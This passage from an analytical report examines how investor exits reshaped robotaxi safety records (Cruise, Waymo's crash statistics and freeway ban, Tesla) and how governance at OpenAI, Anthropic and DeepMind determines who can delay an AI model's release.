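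But cost alone doesn't explain why GM left when it did. Robotaxis were already very expensive in 2022, when GM spent $3.45 billion to buy out SoftBank and take over its commitment. By the end of 2024, Cruise had lost a year of growth while Waymo kept expanding. Waymo had opened its Los Angeles service to everyone and was planning to enter Miami, Atlanta and Austin. So some of the competition that GM complained about was a result of the crash. Cruise had to rebuild its service and its reputation before it could begin to catch up.

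The most likely explanation combines the two. The cost of expansion made GM's support fragile, and the crash then delayed profits for longer than GM was willing to wait. GM might have given up on robotaxis anyway, as Ford did, but probably later. This conclusion is tentative because little of GM's side is public. Records of its board's discussions could settle the matter.

If accidents cost developers their funding mainly by causing delay, investors are a slow and clumsy safeguard. GM funded Cruise most generously in 2022 and 2023, when Cruise was expanding quickly and its leaders were unwilling to ground the fleet. GM ended the funding after Cruise had replaced those leaders, developed a fix for the fault and returned to testing. Regulators stopped Cruise's driverless cars in California within 22 days of the collision, while GM took more than a year to withdraw.

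## Who inherited the self-driving technology, and how safely they drive

By the end of 2024, Uber, Ford, Volkswagen and GM had all stopped funding their robotaxi ventures. The ventures' engineers and software went to new owners, who mostly used them for other purposes. Any passengers the ventures had were left to the companies still running robotaxis. The transfer of technology and the transfer of passengers affect safety in different ways.

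### Where the people and the passengers went

| Venture | Who took on staff or technology | What the new owners worked on | Driverless passengers left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's unit | Aurora | Mainly driverless trucks | None; it had only run tests |
| Argo AI | Ford's subsidiary Latitude AI; Volkswagen; Stack AV, a start-up by Argo's founders | Driver assistance at Ford, self-driving vans at Volkswagen, trucks at Stack AV | None; its driverless cars were still on test |
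| Cruise | GM | Driver assistance in personal cars | Paying passengers, mostly in San Francisco |

Ford and GM put their engineers to work on systems that share the driving with a person. IIHS names Ford's current BlueCruise and GM's current Super Cruise as examples of partial automation. It warns that supervising such a system is monotonous and tiring, and that many drivers trust it too much.

Only Cruise had driverless passengers to lose. *Rise of the machines* reports that Waymo's driverless mileage in San Francisco grew from 70,000 in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024, and Cruise's disappearance in October 2023 presumably helped. But Waymo's mileage also grew from 140,000 to 5 million in a single year in Los Angeles, where Cruise had hardly operated, so much of the San Francisco growth would probably have happened anyway. Some of Cruise's passengers must have gone back to human drivers, but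 nobody knows how many.

Uber found another way to offer driverless rides. Since 2025 its app has sent Waymo's cars to passengers in Austin and Atlanta.

The number of companies with a permit to test self-driving cars with a safety driver has also fallen, from a peak of 58 to 36, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. The committee describes Waymo as the only company with a permit to deploy fully driverless cars, the step beyond testing.

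### Waymo's record on city streets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. By Waymo's own analysis, they had about 183 crashes causing an injury, 82% fewer than the 1,024 that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. They had 3 crashes causing a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 Waymo estimated for human drivers. Because there were so few serious crashes, chance alone could put the true reduction in them anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

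Everything depends on the estimate for human drivers, which Waymo builds in three steps:

1. It takes police-reported crashes and miles driven by passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways.
2. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes per mile.
3. For injury crashes, it assumes that the police never hear about 32% of them and raises the human figure to match. It makes no such correction for serious injuries.

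Without the third step, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. The crash reports are public and Waymo publishes its mileage, so other researchers can repeat the calculation.

The IIHS researchers used a different method and got a similar result. They read the written account of each crash, judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, and made no correction for crashes that human drivers hide. Over Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, they found 81% fewer injury crashes.

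The two analyses agree less well in San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and the IIHS researchers put it at 1.27. Without Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, its figure is about 4.6, still more than three times the IIHS figure. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the same adjustment makes the two human rates almost identical. The second step probably explains the difference in San Francisco, since the IIHS researchers averaged over the whole urban area while Waymo's cars concentrate on its busiest streets. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, but the company's 90% reduction in San Francisco depends heavily on its own weighting. The IIHS figures show reductions there of 76% for injury crashes and only 35% for all crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the 35% may just reflect inconsistent standards for which crashes are reportable.

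Other criticisms concern what the comparison leaves out.

Human averages include people who are drunk, texting or driving aggressively, so beating the average is a modest achievement. *Rise of the machines* cautions that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't make a service "safe". Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that robotaxis would have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. Reimer added that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so old miles may be poor evidence of how safe today's cars are. More than four fifths of the miles date from 2025 or later, though, which weakens that objection.

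Many of the cars also have no passengers to injure. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo cars in reportable crashes were empty. This can't explain most of the gap, though, because crashes in which an airbag went off were also 82% less common, and those don't depend on anyone being in the Waymo car.

Self-driving cars can cause harm without a collision. The Verge Today describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, and notes that such incidents rarely appear in the federal crash data. *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (Turnbull, 2026) mentions reports of Waymo cars in Atlanta passing stopped school buses and driving into a crime scene.

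The biggest gap in the safety evidence is on deaths. Waymo doesn't yet publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it has driven too few miles for a reliable one. The IIHS researchers found no reports of fatal crashes involving any company's self-driving cars in the period they studied, July 2021 to December 2024. At the human rate in their data, Waymo's 50 million miles would have led to about 1.1 fatal crashes, so a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of having none.

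### The freeway ban

Waymo's safety figures also don't cover freeways, where it began offering rides to passengers in California in November 2025. Its cars had problems there within months. Most of the details come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo had to file.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | On six occasions, Waymo cars in Phoenix drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has added safeguards. |
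| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction. |
| 19 May | Waymo's field safety committee restricts freeway driving again. |
| 8 June | Waymo's safety board decides to recall the software in 3,871 cars. |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software, and starts returning to freeways on 25 June. |
| 5 November | Three cars enter an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. |
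| 6 November | A car tries to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that are slowing traffic on Interstate 280. |
| 11 November | The California DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. |

The cars had either failed to recognise the construction zones or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo's June update was supposed to correct both faults and slow the cars near roadworks. The DMV concluded that the update hadn't worked well enough. According to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the department called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working. Waymo replied that the recent construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

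That is only partly reassuring. The table lists at least 16 entries into construction zones. Even if one in every 20 such entries injured a worker, there would be a 44% chance of no injuries in 16 entries. The DMV was judging the danger of a car driving at speed among people on foot, which the crash record can't yet measure. So Waymo can be much safer than human drivers on city streets and still have been unfit for freeways.

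Waymo handled the May incidents well at first, stopping freeway driving the day after the Bay Area incidents. It told TechCrunch that it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily and had notified state and federal regulators itself (quoted in The American Bazaar, 2026). The date of the restriction matches the federal filing. But Waymo was back on freeways 17 days after deciding on the recall, and the fault returned. In November the DMV acted first, and Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too.

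Waymo was under commercial pressure at the time. SFist (2026) reported in May that Waymo planned to provide one million paid rides a week by the end of the year, and in November the company was providing a little over half that. This gave it an obvious reason to hurry, though there is no evidence that managers overruled engineers to reopen the freeways.

### Tesla's crashes and missing miles

Tesla inherited nothing from the closed ventures, but it competes for the same passengers. It launched robotaxis in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human safety monitor. About eight months later, it had reported 14 crashes (Claims Journal, *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months*, 2026). Over an estimated 800,000 miles, that is one crash every 57,000 miles, four times the rate Tesla gives for minor collisions by average drivers (Fortune, 2026).

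This comparison is unsound because the mileage is an estimate, and the crash reports include contacts at walking pace that the figure for human drivers may leave out. Tesla's cars also mostly had monitors on board who could step in. As late as March 2026, only one car was running unsupervised, according to Electrek's *Tesla reports another ‘Robotaxi’ crash, still only has a single unsupervised car* (2026).

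For most of its first year, Tesla was the only operator to black out every crash description it sent to the regulator, calling them confidential business information. It released all 17 descriptions in May 2026, and they showed that the secrecy had made its record look worse than it was. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* concludes that the automated system was not at fault in most of the crashes, though some were worrying. EVwire puts the average speed at 5.9 mph.

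Later reports are mixed:

- From mid-June to mid-July 2026, Tesla reported two incidents, and in both a human driver hit a stopped or parked Tesla, according to Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*.
- Tesla's purpose-built Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months of service, Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, writes. Four happened on driverless duty at about 5 mph or less, and the two that caused injuries happened during faster tests with a driver, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*.
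- In October, the federal regulator began reviewing a petition that accuses Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates that the petition covers 1,000 vehicles and lists no crashes.

In a critical blog post, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) argues that robotaxi crashes are rising faster than miles driven. That may be right, but no one can check unless Tesla publishes its driverless mileage.

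### Aurora, Zoox and the Chinese operators

Aurora, which took over Uber's unit, began driverless truck deliveries in Texas in 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck maker Paccar, although Aurora said the truck didn't need one. This is a small sign that a business partner can make a company more cautious without owning any of it. Aurora's trucks spend most of their time on highways, so Waymo's crash rates and human benchmark aren't fair standards for them. Their record so far doesn't show whether the safety habits Uber's engineers learned after Tempe survived the sale.

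Amazon has owned the robotaxi company Zoox since 2020. The IIHS researchers found 53 crashes involving Zoox vehicles between mid-2021 and the end of 2024, including 10 serious enough that a person would probably have reported them. As with Cruise, the mileage is missing, so these counts can't be converted into a crash rate. Autoblog's *Tesla Robotaxi Faces Fresh Safety Concerns After 5 New Crashes* notes that Waymo and Zoox often gave the regulator more detail than Tesla did.

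Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run driverless taxis in Chinese cities, where the US reporting order doesn't apply. The IIHS method needs a description of each crash and the miles driven on the same roads. Without both, the Chinese companies' records can't be compared with Waymo's.

### How the survivors score

| | Testing before release | Willingness to halt | Candour with regulators | Harm per mile |
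|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Extensive, but its freeway fix failed | Good in April and May; in November the DMV acted first | Good; publishes miles and crash lists | Far below human drivers on city streets; unknown on freeways |
| Tesla | Began with monitors in the cars | No clear case | Poor until May 2026, better since | Unknown |
| Zoox | Little public evidence | Little public evidence | Fair; gives crash details but not miles | Unknown |
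| Aurora | Little independent evidence | Restored an observer when a partner asked | Little public evidence | Unknown |

Waymo scores higher partly because it publishes more, and an equally safe but secretive company would score lower. But publishing is also a form of caution, because it lets outsiders notice early if safety declines.

### Did Alphabet's patience make Waymo careful?

Google started its self-driving project in 2009, and Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. That took 11 years, longer than Argo or Uber's self-driving unit existed and longer than a typical venture fund can wait. Alphabet, Google's parent, paid for Waymo alone until outside investors joined in 2020. In October 2024, weeks before GM gave up on Cruise, Waymo closed a $5.6 billion funding round led by Alphabet. Without such patient investors, Waymo would probably not have lasted long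 enough to build its driving record.

However, an owner's patience alone doesn't make a company careful. GM was increasing its support for Cruise when Cruise's leaders refused to ground the fleet. Tesla was secure enough to be open about its crashes but chose not to be for almost a year. Uber's unit, by contrast, made its most important reforms while its owner was under pressure to cut losses. At most, these cases support the claim that a patient owner gives careful managers enough time to succeed. Alphabet may have chosen careful managers or been lucky to have them, and it also had a valuable reputation to protect.

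Survivorship bias makes it harder to tell whether investor patience leads to safer self-driving cars. Waymo's crash record is too long to be explained by chance, but chance could explain why the company with the best record also had the most patient owner. Dozens of companies have held California test permits, and some that ran out of money might have become as safe as Waymo. Only about five companies are well documented, so one different outcome could reverse the pattern. For example, if a Waymo car had dragged a pedestrian in 2023 instead of a Cruise car, people might now credit GM's patience for Cruise's safety.

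Another possibility is that regulators made Waymo careful. Before developers can deploy cars in California, they must test them for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then another 50,000 without one (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). The mileage requirement does little to screen out unsafe cars. Human drivers in the IIHS data had about four police-reported crashes per million miles, so a car that crashed twice as often would have a 67% chance of completing 50,000 miles without one.

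Waymo's results outside California are also evidence against this explanation. The NTSB criticised Arizona's weak oversight after the Tempe crash, but in Phoenix, where Waymo has driven the most miles, its cars have had 71% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. However, Waymo may use the same software and procedures everywhere to satisfy its strictest regulator.

Permits matter more once a company is operating, because the state can restrict or withdraw them. The DMV took all of Cruise's driverless cars off the road in 2023, but in 2026 it barred Waymo only from freeways and let its city service continue. A regulator can match the penalty to the fault, whereas an investor who withdraws funding usually ends the good work along with the bad.

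### Did the exits make the roads safer?

Robotaxi passengers in San Francisco are probably safer with Cruise gone, because Cruise handled a serious crash badly and the company that remained has a strong record on the same streets. But the DMV had ended Cruise's driverless rides in California 14 months before GM stopped funding Cruise, so GM's decision mainly removed the chance that a reformed Cruise would return as a safer competitor.

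Whether losing such a competitor does harm depends on who drives its miles instead. Suppose a company would have had 2 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers, by Waymo's estimate. If Waymo and human drivers split its miles, closing the company would prevent injury crashes only if Waymo took over at least 57% of them. If its passengers all drove themselves or took ordinary taxis instead, injury crashes would increase.

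Uber's exit looks mildly good for safety, since Aurora took on a unit that had already reformed, and Aurora continued to work on driverless vehicles. Argo's closure looks bad for safety, because Argo seems to have been a fairly careful developer, no accident forced it to close, and Ford moved many of Argo's engineers to a product that relies on a human supervisor.

The exits have also left US driverless travel heavily dependent on one company's software. When seven Waymo cars made the same kind of mistake on the same day, the company restricted its freeway driving. In November, passengers in Phoenix, Miami and Austin lost freeway rides because of faults in California. A second developer with a different system might have made different mistakes, and could have kept some of those passengers out of human-driven cars while Waymo fixed the faults.

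## Investors' rights and the power to delay a release at OpenAI and Anthropic

After the 2023 collision, Cruise's own leaders decided whether to ground its cars, and SoftBank had earlier made $1.35 billion conditional on a launch. Before every release, a frontier lab must similarly decide whether to sell a new model or hold it back for more tests while rivals win customers. At OpenAI and Anthropic, charters and internal policies determine who makes that decision, who can overrule it, and how far investors can punish a delay.

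### When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a non-profit and later added a commercial arm that capped how much its investors could earn. In principle, a cap makes investors more patient, because those who have reached it gain nothing from faster growth. The non-profit's board controlled the commercial arm and could dismiss the chief executive.

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that employees revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

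An independent review found that OpenAI's board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of worries about safety. The dispute wasn't about delaying a model, but it is still the clearest test so far of whether directors at a frontier lab can overrule a chief executive whom investors and staff support. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't force employees to stay or investors to keep funding the company. Directors who blocked a profitable release might also face the threat of losing staff and funding, especially if the delay would reduce the value of employees' shares.

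### OpenAI's new structure

In October 2025, OpenAI converted its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. According to Stokel-Walker, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds only 26% of the shares, but it alone can appoint and remove directors. OpenAI accepted these terms in a memorandum with California's attorney general, so they are probably harder for investors to bargain away than an internal policy would be.

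The memorandum also explicitly authorizes the foundation's Safety and Security Committee to halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds, so the committee doesn't have to prove that anyone broke a rule.

But a release goes ahead unless the committee steps in. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough. To stop a release, the committee has to learn of the danger in time and overrule Altman, who has already outlasted one board as chief executive.

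The foundation owns about a quarter of the company, so it also gains when the company does well, and many of its directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on the law of non-profits, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to limit this conflict of interest. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board without a vote. Aprill considers the settlement better than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly giving out grants. She also points out that OpenAI doesn't have to publish much, which makes it hard to tell how well the arrangement works.

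A stock-market listing would make OpenAI publish more information about itself. OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a listing in June 2026, but Altman said in September that the company had delayed its plans, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). For now, OpenAI's managers don't have a daily share price to watch, but outsiders also can't read a prospectus.

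### How Anthropic's seven directors get their seats

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. NPR reports that it raised $81.3 billion in the offering and another $26 billion privately. Anthropic relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five trustee seats, to protect its public purpose from its investors. Anthropic (2026) says the trustees hold no shares in the company and are independent of its management and investors.

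News reports differ on how many directors the trust can appoint. NPR says four of the seven. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, counts three, plus a fourth whom the trust can nominate but not appoint alone. Anthropic states on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" a majority of the board. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, cites the proposed charter, which requires additional approval for one of the majority's seats. So the trust has four seats but needs someone else's agreement to fill one of them.

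| Directors | Who chooses them | Whose agreement they need |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The trust | Nobody else's |
| One | The trust | The board's nominating committee, for both appointment and removal |
| Three | Shareholders, with the founders holding 50.1% of the votes | Nobody else's |

Ortutay expects the founders to control the nominating committee. Stock-exchange rules normally require independent directors on it, but Anthropic is using an exemption to include Daniela Amodei, its president and the sister of its chief executive, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust can therefore count on choosing only three of the seven directors. If those three wanted to delay a release and the founders' three did not, the seventh director, whom both sides had accepted, would decide.

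The trust can also weaken itself by being slow to fill board seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted in October that one of the trust's four seats had been vacant since May. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie among the six remaining directors.

### The founders' special share

The seven founders get their 50.1% of the votes from a single Class F share, which they own through a joint company and which carries no right to profits. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that issuing more stock can't dilute the share's votes, and that the founders would keep them even if they gave away 98% of their other shares. Those other shares, about 240 million per founder, together make up roughly a tenth of the company.

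Public shareholders hold the remaining 49.9% of the votes, so they can't win a vote that the founders oppose. They would decide the outcome only if no majority of the founders agreed, because the special share then follows the public vote. Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting shares. They also rent computing power to Anthropic, so any influence they have is more likely to come from those contracts.

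Outside investors had a more secure place on Anthropic's board before the listing. According to loops, preferred shareholders elected one director, and issuing new shares without that director's approval could trigger protections for existing investors. Ortutay's account of the new board includes no seat reserved for investors. Anthropic's listing took formal power away from investors, whereas a listing usually exposes managers to more shareholders whose votes matter.

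The founders' share expires once fewer than three founders have remained in the joint company for 90 days. KSL reports that shareholders would then elect three directors by ordinary vote, but the board would also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms. An impatient investor who bought a large stake would have to wait years to replace all the directors shareholders elect, and the trust would still choose a majority of the board.

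### How the founders could end the trust

The trust has no expiry date, but Anthropic's owners can dissolve it. NPR reports that this takes the approval of all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that they might do so in a dispute over whether to delay an advanced model by a couple of months for extra tests.

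Any one founder could prevent this by refusing. A vote would also take time, and dissolving a safety body during a safety dispute would alarm regulators and customers. But the founders might not need to hold a vote, because trustees who expect to lose one may avoid the dispute.

The trustees may also not be the people most likely to start a delay. The four trustees in October were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and a physicist. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its members could probably recognise a conflict of interest at once but may need outside experts to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

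Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law is more favourable. He told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments" he had seen, but also a gamble on the trustees' character. The founders helped choose the first trustees, which could preserve the company's mission or make the trustees less independent.

### Who can stop a release at Anthropic

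Choosing directors gives the trust only indirect control over models. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the prospectus explicitly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. According to Sharma, a team at Anthropic analyses how each model could help cyberattackers before it is released, and the company may delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on whether the risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate.

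Suppose those two approve a model that the trustees consider unsafe. The trustees can give advice and hope that the directors they chose will object. If those directors don't, the trustees can replace three of them, but they need the nominating committee's consent to replace the fourth. Managers could release the model long before the trustees finished replacing directors. Frazier also found no explicit rule in the prospectus that such a decision must go to the board. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trust can hold the company to its mission only up to a point.

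The trustees have a direct veto in one situation. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other developers already create, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the company's risk report. The veto is well placed, because a company in a race will be most tempted to use that argument when a rival has just launched something similar. But someone has to recognise that the case relies heavily on this argument, and Sharma asks who ensures that managers obtain the approvals before they go ahead.

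| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who normally decides | Chief executive or a designate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can stop a release from outside management | The foundation's safety committee, in any case | The trust, directly in one situation and otherwise through directors |
| Financial interest of the overseeing body | 26% of the company | None |
| Who could remove the overseeing body | The memorandum with California protects its powers | All seven founders with a majority of voting shareholders |

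On paper, OpenAI's safety committee has a stronger power to delay a release than Anthropic's trustees, but the trustees have less reason to be tempted by profit. Neither body has publicly stopped a release against the chief executive's wishes, so nobody knows whether either's power would hold up in a serious dispute.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic had to describe its risks before it could sell shares to the public. By Chakravorti's count, about 30% of the 240,000-word filing describes those risks. NPR quotes a warning in the filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society" if companies don't develop and deploy it responsibly. Anthropic also told investors that its safeguards might be inadequate and that it might fail to identify which of its models' abilities needed restricting.

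These warnings make it harder for shareholders to claim later that they weren't told about the costs of caution. Anthropic had said that holding back a model could hurt its competitive position, so an investor who bought the shares accepted that risk. But the warnings also protect a company if it is careless and an accident follows, and lawyers write them with lawsuits in mind.

Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks it plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. As he reads it, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if its rivals don't, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. He also reports that Anthropic's central plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. An investor could reasonably conclude from this that long delays are unlikely.

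Investors would learn more from a figure for safety spending, which accounting rules don't require, than from another warning. Without that figure, shareholders couldn't see whether a company had cut or increased its safety work.

### A pledge not to bend

Before ringing the opening bell on listing day, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its models, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He added, "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure."

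Anthropic has enough money to keep that promise for a while. Its $131 billion in funds doesn't include the money from the listing, and Mowshowitz puts its cash flow in the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). If Anthropic held back a new model for 90 days and lost a tenth of a quarter's revenue as a result, the delay would cost $1.7 billion, or 1.3% of its funds.

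Anthropic's managers also seem willing to accept a bad result when they see a reason for it. In the third quarter, they spent about $5 billion on short-term computing power, which took the company from a $974 million profit in the second quarter to a $567 million loss just before it sold shares to the public. Many of the executives whom Graham and colleagues surveyed would have avoided such a loss. However, investors in a fast-growing company tend to welcome spending on growth, and they may be less forgiving of a loss caused by extra tests.

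Anthropic's spending commitments make its position less comfortable. Rijo reports that it has agreed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power, so $131 billion would cover about 15% of that. Spread evenly over ten years, the payments would be almost $90 billion a year, compared with annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. Anthropic needs rapid growth to pay for this, and a long delay would threaten that growth. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns through billions of dollars.

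Shareholders can't vote the managers out, but they can sell their shares, and a lower share price would reduce employees' wealth. NPR reports that the company's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, an average of up to $44 million each. If a delay lowered the share price by 10%, the average employee could lose up to $4.4 million on paper.

Tallarita thinks these stakes could influence safety decisions. As in Stein's model, the effect should be largest for people who plan to sell soon. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading.

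The founders have more at stake in total, over $20 billion each, but they have promised to give away 80% of it. The share price therefore probably matters less to them personally, though they may still want to give as much as possible to a good cause. Wealth also makes it easier to be patient, and staff who no longer need their salaries can resign if they think a release is reckless.

Founders who keep control of a company can pursue their own goals, which may include moving quickly. Half of the technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, according to data that Lichtenberg cites, and most had no special commitment to safety. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that competition, particularly from Chinese developers, might lead Anthropic and OpenAI to rethink some of their safeguards. Special voting shares do not protect a company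 from that pressure. Altman, speaking in the week of Anthropic's listing, described the contest between labs as a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and said that it called for more caution.

### Who could enforce the promise

Both companies are now public benefit corporations, a legal form whose main advantage is that directors can refuse money. Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk offered so much more than Twitter's advisers thought it was worth that the directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing, even if they considered him the wrong owner. Had Twitter been a public benefit corporation, they could have been required to consider more than the price. Directors selling a conventional AI company might likewise have to accept the highest bid, even from a careless buyer.

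The same freedom makes the duty hard to enforce, because directors can justify either delaying a model to protect the public or releasing it to bring the public its benefits. Kreps expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. The other listed public benefit corporations offer little guidance, since they include a seller of glasses, an insurer and a software company, all much smaller than the two labs.

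Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June, before the listing, that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's shares because of its legal form. If they did, the discount wasn't large enough to prevent a record offering. Nobody can know how much Anthropic would have raised without its public duties.

An outside shareholder who believed Anthropic was ignoring the trust's terms would find it very hard to take the company to court. Sharma reports that the shareholder, or a group, would need to hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year before the case and throughout it. A Reuters story carried by KSL put the company's expected value at $1.5 trillion. Even if half of that were in non-voting shares, a 10% stake in the rest would cost $75 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders' joint company can also enforce the terms, but the founders and the company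 are the parties the trust is meant to check.

Publicity may therefore be more effective than lawsuits. Gadinis expects Anthropic to disclose much more if it goes public, partly because the law requires it and partly because the company will want investors' trust. Delaware law also requires a public benefit corporation to report regularly on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti objects that Anthropic's reports so far describe its efforts rather than their results. A list of delayed releases, with the reason for each delay and its cost, would be much better evidence that the company was keeping Amodei's promise.

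## What happens to safety when AI companies are bought or merged

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote safety protections into charters and policies that their own leaders accepted. Founders who sell an AI company can ask the buyer for similar protections, but the buyer then controls the budget and the board. Five deals give some idea of what happens afterwards: Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014, three licence-and-hire deals in 2024, and xAI's merger into SpaceX in February 2026.

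### DeepMind's search for an independent check

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in London, sold it to Google because he expected the AI race to depend on who could keep paying for it, according to a Sebastian Mallaby biography described in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). Google bought the whole company, and Hassabis still runs it. An independent ethics board was reportedly a condition of the sale. In a chronology included in *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, Andreas Kirsch writes that the board met once, informally, in 2015, and that the arrangement then effectively lapsed.

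Hassabis and another co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman, also tried to make DeepMind independent again. They persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion, and their lawyers and bankers pressed Google for three years. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), DeepMind's managers had proposed a partial spin-out and a legal structure that non-profits use. Google's parent, Alphabet, called off the talks in April 2021, and the job of reviewing DeepMind's work went to an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives.

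Independence would have been expensive for DeepMind. It lost £477 million in 2019, and Google waived a £1.1 billion loan to it that year (Thomson, 2020, *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount*). At that rate of loss, Hoffman's $1 billion would have lasted about 18 months, or only a year if DeepMind had also lost its revenue. Like OpenAI, an independent DeepMind would soon have been looking for new investors.

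Google has remained patient with DeepMind. When Axios asked Hassabis at Davos about pressure to make money from advertising, he said that DeepMind felt no immediate need for "knee-jerk decisions". OpenAI, which was already testing advertisements, expected to lose $14 billion in 2026.

It is harder to tell whether this patience made DeepMind more careful. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the third version of DeepMind's policy for dangerous models, which covers more kinds of risk and refines how the lab assesses them. But METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists similar policies from eleven other developers. These include OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on outside investors, so a lab doesn't need a patient parent company to write such a policy.

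### The Pentagon contract

Military work was a harder test of the safeguards around DeepMind. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which Google's AI analysed drone video for the Pentagon. Google let the contract expire and pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms. It removed the pledge from its website in February 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose".

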